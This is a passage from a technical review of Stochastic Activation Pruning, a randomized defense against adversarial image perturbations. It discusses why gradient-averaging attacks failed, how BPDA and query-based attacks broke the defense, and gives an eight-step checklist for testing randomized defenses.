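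The angle grows when gradients are noisier and shrinks when the attacker uses more draws. Däubener and Fischer confirmed the effect of more draws on an adversarially trained network whose last-layer weights they randomized. The network classified CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. With one, five and ten draws per attack, the average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.26 to 0.27, and accuracy fell from 48.0% to 45.0% to 43.9%. In a linear classifier, those cosines would mean traveling 4.9, 3.9 and 3.7 times the shortest distance.

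They also compared networks of the same design with different amounts of randomness. One pair classified small pictures of clothing and drew their weights at random on every pass. This pair was a Bayesian network and an "infinite mixture" trained to make its predictions vary more. The mixture's gradient entries had about three times the standard deviation (0.096 against 0.032), and the mixture was more accurate under attack. The other pair were CIFAR-10 networks that kept dropout on at test time.

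| Network | Unaltered images, 1 pass | Unaltered images, 100 passes | Attacked images, 1 pass | Attacked images, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Dropout rate 0.3 | 92.1% | 92.7% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Dropout rate 0.6 | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

The attacks in the table used 100 draws. Averaging more passes at test time barely changed robustness in three of the four networks. By the theorem, this is because averaging brings the classifier's gradient closer to the attack direction but also shortens the gradient, and on average the two effects cancel. For SAP, this suggests that the missing average made the 2018 copy easy to attack only indirectly, by leading the attackers to double the sampling count.

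The infinite mixture is an exception and may be the closest match to SAP, because its single passes are much less accurate than its averaged ones. Averaging raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on unaltered images and 3.3 points on attacked ones. The comparison with SAP is limited in any case, because Däubener and Fischer trained most of their networks with the randomness switched on, and their theory assumes that the random draws don't depend on the input.

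They also argue that an attacker can't remove the protection completely, however many draws the attack uses, because the classifier makes new draws when it labels the image. The repaired attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1% at ε = 0.031, so any remaining protection was negligible in that case.

### Small steps average the noise too

An iterative attack makes new random draws at every step, so it averages out noise across steps as well as within them. Suppose a pixel's gradient has the right sign 56% of the time and each PGD step is a hundredth of ε. The pixel then moves a net one step in the right direction about every eight iterations. After roughly 800 iterations it gets close to the correct edge of its allowed range, then hovers about 3.5 steps away, with about 97% of the largest useful change. Even with a signal-to-noise ratio ten times lower, getting there would take about 8,000 iterations.

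Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found this effect in practice in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). They reran published attacks against five randomized defenses, but without EOT, using one random draw per step. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, with smaller steps or more of them where necessary. Against one defense that randomly transforms the image, the attack succeeded on 99.0% of images with 1,000 gradient computations, while the original attack used 30,000 and succeeded on 100%.

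Against SAP, one of the five, an attack of 500 steps with one draw per step succeeded on every image, as did 500 steps with ten draws per step. However, Gao and colleagues used the official code of the original attacks, which for SAP contains the weakened copy of the defense. Their result shows that averaging gradients was unnecessary against that copy, but not whether it is necessary against the correct defense.

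Gao and colleagues did find cases where EOT helps. One defense adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 (half the brightness range), a targeted attack of 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images. An attack of 1,000 steps with one draw each used the same amount of computation and succeeded on 34.8%. They concluded that EOT is worth using only when a defense is random enough.

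The correct version of SAP resisted more than 10,000 iterations of an attack that used EOT. SAP's noise is lopsided, and PGD handles lopsided noise badly because it uses only the sign of the gradient. Symmetric noise would have to be extremely strong to have the same effect.

In a hypothetical example, a pixel's gradient has two parts. Strong units contribute −0.08 in every draw. A weak unit survives in 2% of draws and contributes 10 when it does, or 0.2 on average. The mean gradient is therefore +0.12, so the attacker should increase the pixel's value. But if each step sums the gradients from ten draws, the weak unit survives in none of them in 82% of steps, so the sum is negative and the attacker decreases the value. More iterations make the pixel more likely to end at the wrong edge of its allowed range. With 100 draws per step, the value would increase in 87% of steps.

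A real gradient sums over many units, so it is less lopsided than the one in this example. But the example shows why ten draws in each of 1,000 steps can be worse than 100 draws in each of 100 steps, even though both use 10,000 backward passes. The early version of the 2018 paper dealt with exploding gradients by clipping large ones, which would reduce the weak unit's contribution further.

### The term a backward pass omits

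Averaging can only recover the mean of whatever the attacker computes, and for SAP that mean may be wrong. EOT leaves out the sum that accounts for the image's influence on P(s | x), the probability of each pruning draw. The identity ∇P = P ∇log P turns this missing sum into an average over draws:

$$\sum_s J_s(x)\,\nabla_x P(s \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[J_s(x)\,\nabla_x \log P(s \mid x)\big].$$

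This average is called the score-function term, and researchers knew how to estimate such terms well before SAP. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013) considers a unit that outputs 1 with probability σ(a) and 0 otherwise, where a is its input and σ is the logistic function. The paper proves that the average of (h − σ(a))·J, where h is the unit's random output and J is the loss, equals the gradient of the average loss with respect to a. This estimate is noisy because it multiplies each unit's term by the loss of the whole network, which also varies with the randomness of every other unit. The paper also shows that subtracting a typical loss from J reduces this noise without introducing a bias.

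A single SAP unit shows how large the missing term can be. Scaling keeps the unit's mean output at h, so the correct average derivative is 1. Now differentiate the output for a fixed draw, including the 1/q. Writing q′ for the rate at which q changes with h, the derivative is 1/q − hq′/q² when the unit survives and 0 when it doesn't. On average, that comes to

$$q\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{h\,q'}{q^2}\right) = 1 - \frac{h\,q'}{q}.$$

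The score-function term supplies the missing hq′/q. It is the output h/q multiplied by q′, the rate at which survival becomes more likely.

Differentiating 1/q also adds effects between units to the gradient that don't exist on average. If one activation rises, it takes a larger share of the samples, so the other units survive less often and SAP scales them up more when they do. For a fixed draw, raising one activation therefore appears to increase the outputs of the others. The table gives the average derivatives for the example layer with activations 4, 2, 1 and 1 and r = 4.

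| Activation | Derivative with respect to itself (correct value 1) | Derivative with respect to any other activation (correct value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

These errors cancel if all four activations grow in proportion, because the survival chances then stay the same. But an attacker normally has to change the activations' relative sizes to get a different label, and then the errors matter.

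The bias can even reverse the sign of a derivative. Suppose a unit in the next layer sums the four activations with weights of 1, 1, −0.5 and 0. Raising the third activation lowers the mean of this sum at a rate of 0.5, but the biased derivative is −0.5 × 0.29 + 0.13 + 0.15, or about +0.14. An attacker who wants a larger sum would therefore raise the third activation and make the sum smaller, and averaging over more draws would not fix this.

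The attacker can avoid most of this by treating 1/q as a constant in the backward pass. A surviving unit then has a derivative of 1/q, so the derivative averages to exactly 1 over the random pruning, and the false effects between units disappear. The gradient of a single layer's mean output is then unbiased.

Some of it returns once a nonlinear function follows. If F is that function and u = h/q is the unit's output when it survives, the true derivative of the average of F exceeds the computed one by

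$$q'\,\big[F(u) - F(0) - u\,F'(u)\big].$$

The bracket is zero if F is a straight line, but not if F subtracts 1.5 and then applies a ReLU. With that F, holding 1/q constant gives the unit with activation 2 an average derivative of 1, while the true value is 0.76. This error is milder than those in the table and leaves the sign correct, but such errors can add up over many layers.

It is unknown whether the 2018 attack's code differentiated 1/q. Athalye and colleagues mention only that dividing by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode, which can happen either way. The same is unknown for the rerun against the correct defense, so the size of this bias in the failed attack is also unknown.

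### Averaged outputs and separate losses

Even with a correct gradient of the average loss, the attacker would optimize a slightly different quantity from the one the defender uses, because the defender averages the pruned networks' outputs and the attacker averages their losses.

Däubener and Fischer note that the two procedures give the same gradient if the loss is linear in the outputs, such as the correct class's score minus the score of one fixed wrong class. The gradients generally differ for the cross-entropy loss. The same problem arises when researchers train a model through random estimates of its output. *Learning Neural Antiderivatives* (2025) traces part of the resulting bias to the dependence between two random factors in the gradient. This part grows with the variance of the estimates, which is large under SAP's heavy pruning.

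Suppose an image has two possible classes, and 70% of pruned networks give the correct class a probability of 0.9 while the other 30% give it 0.01. The average is 0.63, so the defended classifier is right. To fool it, the attacker has to lower the correct class's probability in the networks that are still right. But the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a network's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The slope is therefore almost ten times as steep for the networks that are already wrong, and they get 81% of the total weight when the attacker averages the gradients.

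The averaged output instead changes with each network's score at a rate of p(1 − p). By that measure, networks that are already wrong should get only 4.5% of the weight. Making a confidently wrong network even more wrong barely changes the average, yet the attacker's gradient mostly reflects how to do that.

An attacker could fix this by averaging the outputs of several draws before computing the loss. The repaired attack still computes the loss from one pruned network at a time, but it reduces the problem's effect by always running the backward pass through the unpruned network. With two classes, the draw then changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so PGD takes the same step whichever draw it gets. With ten classes, the draw still affects which wrong label the attacker pushes toward.

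### Why the unpruned network's gradient works

The attacker needs the gradient of the averaged defense, which the unpruned network's gradient approximates fairly well without any pruning noise. Because SAP's scaling preserves means, the average over many random prunings can differ from the unpruned value only where the network is nonlinear. A ReLU is linear except at zero, so it causes little difference when its input is far from zero compared with the noise.

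If s is the unpruned sum and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the ReLU's average output is sΦ(s/σ) + σφ(s/σ), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of this average with respect to s is Φ(s/σ). The table gives outputs in units of σ.

| Unpruned sum | Unpruned output | Average output with noise | Unpruned slope | Average slope with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.01 | 1 | 0.98 |
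| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.84 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

In a single draw, the slope is either 1 or 0. When the unpruned sum is 1, a draw turns the unit off 16% of the time, and the backward pass then loses all the gradient through that unit. The unpruned network always has a slope of 1 there, and the best value would be 0.84, so its error is small and constant.

The stronger the noise, the more units are close enough to zero for it to switch them on or off. In a layer where half the units are off and the others are equally active, with weights as often positive as negative, SAP-100 adds noise about 40% as large as a typical sum. In any one draw, this switches roughly one in eight units of the next layer on or off. Later layers receive inputs that are already noisy and add more noise, so the approximation gets worse with depth. These formulas alone don't guarantee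 that it is good enough for a 20-layer network.

A fixed error can still do much less harm than noise. If the unpruned gradient had the correct sign on 75% of the pixels, it would beat an average of 100 pruned draws (69%) but lose to an average of 1,000 (94%), assuming each draw has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05 and the average has no bias. The one-step results of Dhillon and colleagues at λ = 1 are limited evidence but fit this pattern, since a single backward pass through the unpruned network did more damage than 100 passes through SAP.

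Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) found a similar advantage with a different kind of defense. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, they built ROSS, a detector that flags images unlike those a classifier was trained on. ROSS computes an existing detector's score for several copies of the image with Gaussian noise added, then combines the median score with a measure of the scores' spread. The researchers attacked ROSS in two ways, with EOT through the whole randomized detector and with ordinary PGD on the original score without the noise.

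EOT was a weaker attack than PGD in a CIFAR-10 test at ε = 4/255 with five noisy copies. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, was about three percentage points higher under EOT. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepted was about seven points lower. Stoica and colleagues' explanation is that the original score's gradient gives a precise direction, whereas EOT's estimates have high variance.

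The differences are modest, and the paper describes this test only briefly. But ROSS adds noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the image, so EOT's gradient isn't missing a score-function term there. The original score's gradient can therefore work better for the attacker even when a defense lacks the bias caused by SAP's changing survival chances.

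## How much robustness is left?

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the correctly built defense has essentially no robustness. Dhillon and Carlini measured 0.1% accuracy under attack, and a better attack could only lower that figure. That accuracy amounts to about ten of the 10,000 test images, while random guessing would get about 1,000 right.

The result also covers every larger bound, because a change of at most 0.031 per pixel satisfies any looser limit. It does not cover smaller bounds, and the erratum reports results only for this dataset and bound. Two other teams published attacks on SAP in 2019, but neither tested the defense as originally specified.

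### An attack that needs no gradients

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, attacked SAP without ever running a backward pass. Their attacker sees only the probabilities that the classifier returns. Instead of adjusting a single image, the attack adjusts the center μ of a cloud of images:

1. Draw 300 random points around μ and turn each one into an image within the perturbation bound.
2. Send the 300 images to the classifier and score each by how far the correct class is ahead of the strongest wrong class.
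3. Move μ toward the points with low scores.
4. Repeat up to 600 times, then draw images around the final μ until one fools the classifier.

The third step is

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \frac{\eta}{b\,\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \hat f_i\, z_i ,$$

where b is the number of points (300), zᵢ is the random direction of point i, σ is the spread of the cloud and η is a step size. The score f̂ᵢ is standardized, so it is negative for points that did better than average for the attacker, and μ moves toward those. At these settings, the attack can use 180,000 queries on one image.

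Li and colleagues used the SAP model from Athalye and colleagues' released code, so they attacked the weakened copy. They compared their attack with two older attacks that also rely on queries. QL estimates a gradient from the classifier's outputs on random variations of the image, then takes PGD steps. ZOO estimates the gradient from finite differences, by changing a pixel slightly and measuring the effect on the output. All results are for ε = 0.031.

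| Attack | Success on the weakened copy of SAP | Success on an undefended network |
|---|---|---|
| NATTACK | 100% | 100% |
| QL | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| ZOO | 5.9% | 99.3% |

(Li and colleagues also list 100% success on SAP for an attack they label BPDA. This was the attack code released in 2018, not the attack that Dhillon and Carlini developed later.)

Someone who had tested the copy only with ZOO would have concluded that it withstood 94% of attacks. The reason is probably the noise between one query and the next. ZOO estimates the gradient entry for pixel j as

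$$\frac{J(x + h e_j) - J(x - h e_j)}{2h},$$

where eⱼ stands for a change to that pixel alone and h is a small number. Suppose the true entry is 0.1 and h is 0.001. The two losses should then differ by 0.0002. But each query gets its own pruning draw, and if the loss varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise in the difference is about 350 times as large as the difference itself. NATTACK compares images that differ by about as much as the bound allows, so the differences it has to detect are much bigger.

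ZOO's failure is therefore weak evidence that SAP is robust. ZOO also had a 0.0% success rate against thermometer encoding, the defense that recodes each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, yet NATTACK succeeded against that defense on every image. Thermometer encoding has no randomness, but a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its code unchanged, so ZOO's finite difference is usually zero.

NATTACK's success rate rose much more slowly over the iterations against SAP than against the undefended network, and Li and colleagues concluded that SAP has an advantage when the attacker's time or number of queries is limited. The delay was small in absolute terms, since the attack took an average of 29.4 seconds per adversarial example on a machine with four graphics cards.

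They list SAP's accuracy on unaltered images as 93.3%, which is hard to explain because the SAP paper and the erratum both report about 83%. The figure is even higher than the 92.3% they give elsewhere for the unpruned network. Their version may have pruned more lightly than the one described in the erratum, or they may have measured accuracy differently. Either way, their experiment can't substitute for a test of SAP-100.

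It isn't clear how well NATTACK would do against the correct defense. Each pass would be noisier, but the attacker would receive the average of 100 passes, which could well be less noisy than a single answer from the copy. The averaging might therefore make SAP easier to attack through queries. Each query would also take a hundred times as much computation, which an attacker with a private copy of the network would have to supply.

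### SAP in a single layer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, used SAP as a baseline. They applied it at only one place in a small CIFAR-10 network, between two fully connected layers of 256 units each, whereas Dhillon and colleagues had pruned after every ReLU.

With so little pruning, SAP had almost no effect. Accuracy on unaltered images was 79.16% with it and 79.17% without it. Under PGD attacks of several strengths, the mean defense rate (the share of attacks that failed) was 29.40% with SAP and 29.18% without it. Both rates overstate the network's robustness, because the attacks were targeted and the average includes weak ones. At ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), every attack on SAP succeeded.

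Wang and colleagues also measured how much the gradient at each pixel varied between random draws.

| Defense | Standard deviation of the gradient | Mean defense rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.18% |
| SAP in one layer | 0.0343 | 29.40% |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.1143 | 29.60% |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 0.5186 | 32.62% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.6413 | 39.92% |

Attacks failed more often when the gradient was noisier. SAP had the least noise of the four defenses, as expected when only one layer is pruned. In the simple path model used earlier to estimate gradient noise, a path through units at twice the layer mean has a variance of about 0.16 with one pruned layer and about 15 with 19. So this experiment shows that a very mild form of SAP offers no protection, which is a much weaker finding than the one in the erratum.

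More usefully, Wang and colleagues compared three attacks on SAP, using the gradient from one random draw, the average of ten gradients, and the gradient with the randomness switched off while they made the adversarial examples. Averaging helped only marginally. Switching the randomness off worked about as well as averaging, with a tenth of the gradient computations. This last method, a transfer attack from the unpruned network, was published a year before Dhillon and Carlini found that the unpruned network's gradient was the way to break the full defense. Wang and colleagues had little reason to conclude this about SAP, since every attack they tried worked against their version of it.

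### Does a slower attack count as robustness?

A defense that always fails eventually might still be worth having if it makes attacks require much more computation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, attributes SAP's robustness to randomness that makes gradients hard for an attacker to compute. If that is the whole benefit, SAP only increases the computation an attack requires.

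Athalye and colleagues don't count a defense as robust just because attacking it takes more computation. They consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand iterations. Robust accuracy depends on whether a harmful change to the input exists within the bound, and a slow search doesn't remove that change. The search may also become faster or more affordable, because computing gets cheaper and someone may find a shortcut. Both objections apply to SAP. The attack in the SAP paper used up to 1,000 backward passes for a single step, while the 2020 attack needs only one. For an attacker who knows the trick, a step takes about as much computation as it would against an undefended network.

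Sharad, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, are more sympathetic to the idea of making attacks take more work. They studied three defenses that randomize the image before classifying it, by cropping and rescaling it, by adding noise to the pixels, or by adding noise and then reducing the number of colors. Attackers with full knowledge defeated all three, but needed more iterations when there was more randomness. To reach a confidence of 0.6 in the wrong label, the attack on the noise defense needed about 35 iterations, and about 100 when the noise was doubled. For noise with fewer colors, the count rose from 45 to 140. Against defenses with no randomness, fewer than 20 iterations were enough to reach a confidence of 0.8.

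Sharad and colleagues suggest that the increase in iterations "may be good enough" where an attacker has little time. The increase is large in relative terms, but 140 iterations is still a short attack, and Athalye and colleagues would routinely allow several thousand. Sharad and colleagues also found that the attacker had to change the image more, which is robustness in the ordinary sense, provided that no better attack would succeed with a smaller change.

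The argument for making attacks more laborious is strongest when the attacker doesn't have the network. A company that sells access to a classifier can't control how much computing its customers do on their own computers, but it can charge for queries, limit them, or look for suspicious patterns in them. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that a long run of similar queries takes time and may attract attention. The defense it proposes is fairly similar to SAP. It adds noise to a network's hidden features, and in the paper's experiments this made query attacks less successful. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) reports similar success with random noise and explains that these attacks find their direction by comparing the exact answers to consecutive queries. Researchers are still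 working on such defenses, as in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026).

So a threat model can reasonably include a limit on queries, but not one on computing. The slow rise of NATTACK's success rate is some evidence that SAP would help against an attacker with limited queries, but there are two complications.

The attacker may not need queries. SAP's main appeal is that a defender can add it to a network that someone else has already trained. If that network is public, the attacker can download it, make adversarial examples on it and submit only the finished images. In the erratum, this kind of transfer attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label on 70% of images. Limiting queries protects a defender only if the attacker has neither the weights nor a good substitute for them.

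Randomness also creates an opening of its own. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, considered an attacker who submits the same image again and again and needs to succeed only once. If a randomized classifier labels the image correctly with probability p on each attempt, it gets all N attempts right with probability

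$$p^N .$$

If a randomized classifier has a 99% chance of withstanding each independent attempt, it has only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 of them. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so repeating an attempt doesn't help the attacker. Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing, a defense that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, the random version was less robust to repeated attempts than a version that reused the same noise, even with 100 copies per vote. They accept, however, that randomness helps against attackers who search for an adversarial example by querying the classifier.

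An SAP defender who answers from a single pruned network gives the attacker noisy feedback, which hampers a search but makes a lucky wrong label more likely. Averaging 100 passes nearly eliminates lucky wrong labels, but it also removes most of the noise that hampers the search. There appears to be no published test of the correct defense under a query limit, so nobody knows whether some number of passes would be a good compromise.

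### Claims that remain untested

Dhillon and colleagues claimed that SAP was robust on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, but their main results were for other settings, which the corrected attack did not address.

SAP looked best at the smaller bounds of λ = 1, 2 and 4, or ε of about 0.004 to 0.016. An attacker who needs the full 0.031 to fool the classifier on some image would fail at these bounds. Accuracy must be higher than 0.1% at some smaller bound, because it returns to about 83% when the bound is zero. It is still unclear whether SAP beats the unpruned network at any bound between zero and 0.031.

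The best evidence on the correct defense is still Dhillon and colleagues' transfer attack. SAP-100 was nine points more accurate than the unpruned network at λ = 1, but this may only be because some adversarial examples failed to transfer. The only stronger attack at a small bound, from 2018, left 9% accuracy at ε = 0.015, but it was run on the weakened copy. There seems to be no later test of the correct defense at these bounds. Running the 2020 attack on both networks at λ = 1, 2 and 4 would probably show how much robustness is left.

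Dhillon and colleagues reported that adding SAP to an adversarially trained network helped at large perturbation bounds. The 0.1% result doesn't refute this, because an adversarially trained network is already somewhat robust and would probably keep most of that robustness with SAP added. Tests are needed to show whether SAP adds any more.

The only later experiment that seems to bear on this is in Sharma's *Game Theory for Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2021), and it doesn't settle the question. Sharma added pruning like SAP's after the last two convolutional layers of an 18-layer network, and made adversarial examples with one FGSM step at ε = 0.05 on the unpruned version. Average accuracy over 50 randomly pruned networks was 28.2%, compared with 15.64% without pruning. But a single step computed on the unpruned network is a weak attack. Sharma also states that the network was adversarially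 trained, which is doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives the same design's accuracy under FGSM at this bound as 13.26% with ordinary training and 42.80% with adversarial training, and the 15.64% baseline is much closer to the first.

Athalye and colleagues tested two other defenses from 2018 in a similar combination with adversarial training, and neither helped. PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, added no robustness to an adversarially trained network. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy at ε = 0.031, well below that of adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute this partly to the weak attack used in training. SAP would not introduce that problem if the defender trained the network first and added the pruning afterward. SAP could still be harmless or slightly useful.

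No later work seems to have tested SAP on the Atari games or any other reinforcement learning task. The original gains were measured against an attack that averaged gradients over pruning draws, so the attack may have been weak there too. The 2020 attack should be easy to adapt, since the game-playing network also has ReLU layers and an unpruned version to supply the gradient.

In games, the speed of an attack could also matter, because the attacker has to alter each screen before the player acts on it. Averaging 100 backward passes for every screen might be too slow. But one backward pass through the unpruned network would take no longer than an attack on an undefended player, so a fast but somewhat inaccurate attack remains possible. Experiments would be needed to tell whether it works well enough.

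Dhillon and colleagues tested only one design for image classification, the 20-layer ResNet, and the erratum doesn't name the network it used. Later experiments used other designs, but Li and colleagues tested the weakened copy, Wang and colleagues pruned only one layer, and Sharma pruned only two. No published test seems to apply the full defense to a much deeper network or to a larger image dataset such as ImageNet.

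Depth could matter because the unpruned network approximates the pruned ones less well as SAP prunes more layers. In a network with 100 layers, the 2020 attack might need more steps or a better substitute for the backward pass. But the same mismatch also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Sampling more units per layer would reduce the mismatch, though it would also make the defended network more like the unpruned one.

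## How should a randomized defense be tested today?

The SAP case suggests first checking that the randomized classifier being tested is the right one, then attacking it both with and without its randomness. Most of these checks are old advice, but the SAP case can be used to check which of them would have caught a real failure.

### Eight steps, tried on SAP

1. Rebuild the defense with its published settings and compare its accuracy on unaltered images with the published figure. If they differ, look for the cause instead of adjusting a setting. With SAP, this would probably have led the attackers to the missing average. Athalye and colleagues had themselves called a complete description, with every setting, a prerequisite for testable claims.

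2. State how many passes go into each answer and how the defense combines them, and report the accuracy of a single pass too. Two separate figures in the SAP paper would have made the averaging hard to overlook.

3. Attack with gradients computed through the randomized network, and keep doubling the number of draws per step until accuracy stops falling. SAP's authors used ten draws per step in their iterative attack and got 76.7% at λ = 4. Their one-step attack was still improving beyond 100 draws, so ten were probably too few. Even a curve that has gone flat proves little, because averaging can't correct a biased gradient.

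4. Switch the randomness off, make adversarial examples on this noise-free copy, and test them on the full defense. SAP's authors did this, and accuracy at λ = 4 fell to 50.8%. The attack takes one backward pass per step, so there is little reason to skip it.

5. Run the forward pass with the randomness on and the backward pass with it off, using BPDA. This is the attack that reduced the correctly built SAP to 0.1% at ε = 0.031.

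6. Run an attack that uses no gradients, with enough queries and large enough changes between them to overcome the noise. The choice of attack matters a great deal, since ZOO mostly failed on the weakened copy of SAP and NATTACK always succeeded. Nobody appears to have run either on the correct defense.

7. Raise the perturbation bound until accuracy reaches zero. SAP would have raised little suspicion here, since its accuracy under the original attack was already close to guessing at λ = 64. An attack can be poor at small bounds and still work at large ones.

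8. Score the finished images on fresh draws, using the defense's own rule for combining passes. The 0.1% for SAP comes from averages over 100 passes.

Step 5 should not replace step 3, because BPDA can also weaken an attack. One-line changes broke the Sabre defense twice, and Carlini (2024) explains the two bugs behind this in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. The first version used BPDA where it weakened the attack, while the revised version left it out of a rounding step that needed it. Trying both kinds of gradient would have exposed both bugs.

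The same defense also failed step 7. Its paper claimed more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at a bound of 0.5, but that bound lets an attacker turn every image plain gray, which limits accuracy on ten classes to about 10%. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%), although an attacker could have kept accuracy at 83% by leaving the images unchanged.

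Fresh draws matter because an attack can appear to succeed by luck. Suppose a randomized classifier labels an image correctly 95% of the time. An attack that checks one pass after each of 100 steps, and stops at the first error, will appear to succeed 99.4% of the time even if its changes to the image have no effect. On fresh draws, the classifier will still be right 95% of the time.

The opposite mistake is to optimize an attack against a few fixed random draws. The original evaluation of the resizing and padding defense did this, and its strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. EOT later reduced that accuracy to 0.0%.

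Athalye and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. With a randomized classifier, the tester should choose the best attack for each image using one set of random draws and score that attack on a separate set. Otherwise, each extra attack adds another chance that a random misclassification will be counted as a successful attack.

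### The warning signs, and a defense that passed them

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defense may be masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the bound finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
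- A larger bound doesn't make the attack more successful.

SAP's original results showed the first two signs but not the last, since accuracy fell steadily as the bound grew. Testing by random sampling would have taken a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more points per image, which requires at least ten million forward passes per image if each answer takes 100 passes.

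The list came with a warning that it might not cover every case of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers were treating it as complete. They cite eight papers that took the absence of the five signs as evidence that a defense was sound.

Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and learns during training how much to add. The paper that introduced PNI had found none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without PNI on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. The table gives results at ε = 4/255.

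| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, one draw per step | PGD, 25 draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | (no randomness) |
| Noise on weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise on layer outputs | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

When the attack used one draw per step, PNI seemed to add up to ten percentage points of robustness. With 25 draws, both noisy networks were less robust than the one without noise. The same happened in all 16 comparisons that Popovic and colleagues made across two network designs, two bounds and several kinds of noise. The comparison with the noise-free network is slightly unfair to PNI, because the attack with 25 draws used 25 times as many backward passes. But the extra computation can't explain away the drop in robustness from 60.6% to 44.5% on the same noisy network.

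Popovic and colleagues don't explain why noise would make a network less robust than no noise, but the noise's effect on adversarial training may be the reason. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses combined with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone, because a network trained on weak attacks doesn't learn to resist strong ones. PNI's noise could weaken the attack used in training just as it weakens the attack used in testing.

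Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but they warn that even this may miss some cases. For example, EOT failed against the correct version of SAP, which had shown two warning signs, although it exposed PNI, which had shown none. A tester who relied on either check alone would have been wrong about one of these defenses.

### Why a standard attack can miss

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of researchers who tried to test their defense with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defense, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated,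 since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

They also found that the necessary tools already existed, so the problem was choosing and applying them. The same was true of SAP, since BPDA was already available in 2018.

Applying general advice to SAP still takes some judgment. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the entire defense if it is differentiable from end to end. Taken literally, that means computing gradients through SAP's pruning, which is the approach that failed. But they advise attacking "(a function close to) the full defense," and the unpruned network is such a function. They also recommend a loss for which a higher value reliably means a stronger attack. The average of many separate losses doesn't meet this standard for SAP, since it can rise while the averaged classifier keeps giving the right answer.

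AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, aims to work without any tuning. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) describe its two versions in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. The standard version runs four attacks, including Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses no gradients. The version for randomized defenses runs only two attacks, both forms of PGD with different losses, and by default averages gradients over 20 random draws per step.

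Both forms of PGD adjust their step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the bound and check progress at set points. If fewer than about three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step size and return to the best image found. On a randomized classifier, a high loss may be partly due to chance, so these decisions could be less reliable.

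The randomized version would probably have overestimated SAP's robustness. It computes gradients through the defense, as the failed 2018 attack did. Taking 20 draws per step instead of ten reduces noise by only about 30% and doesn't correct any bias. It also lacks BPDA, a transfer attack from a noise-free copy and a gradient-free attack, so a tester would have to add all three.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, avoids the problem by not accepting classifiers with randomness in the forward pass. It also requires that classifiers generally have non-zero gradients and contain no optimization loop. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) set these rules in *RobustBench* because, they argue, defenses that break them often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness. They make an exception for defenses with provable guarantees. They also welcome results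 from adaptive attacks, because they want the ranking to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each classifier.

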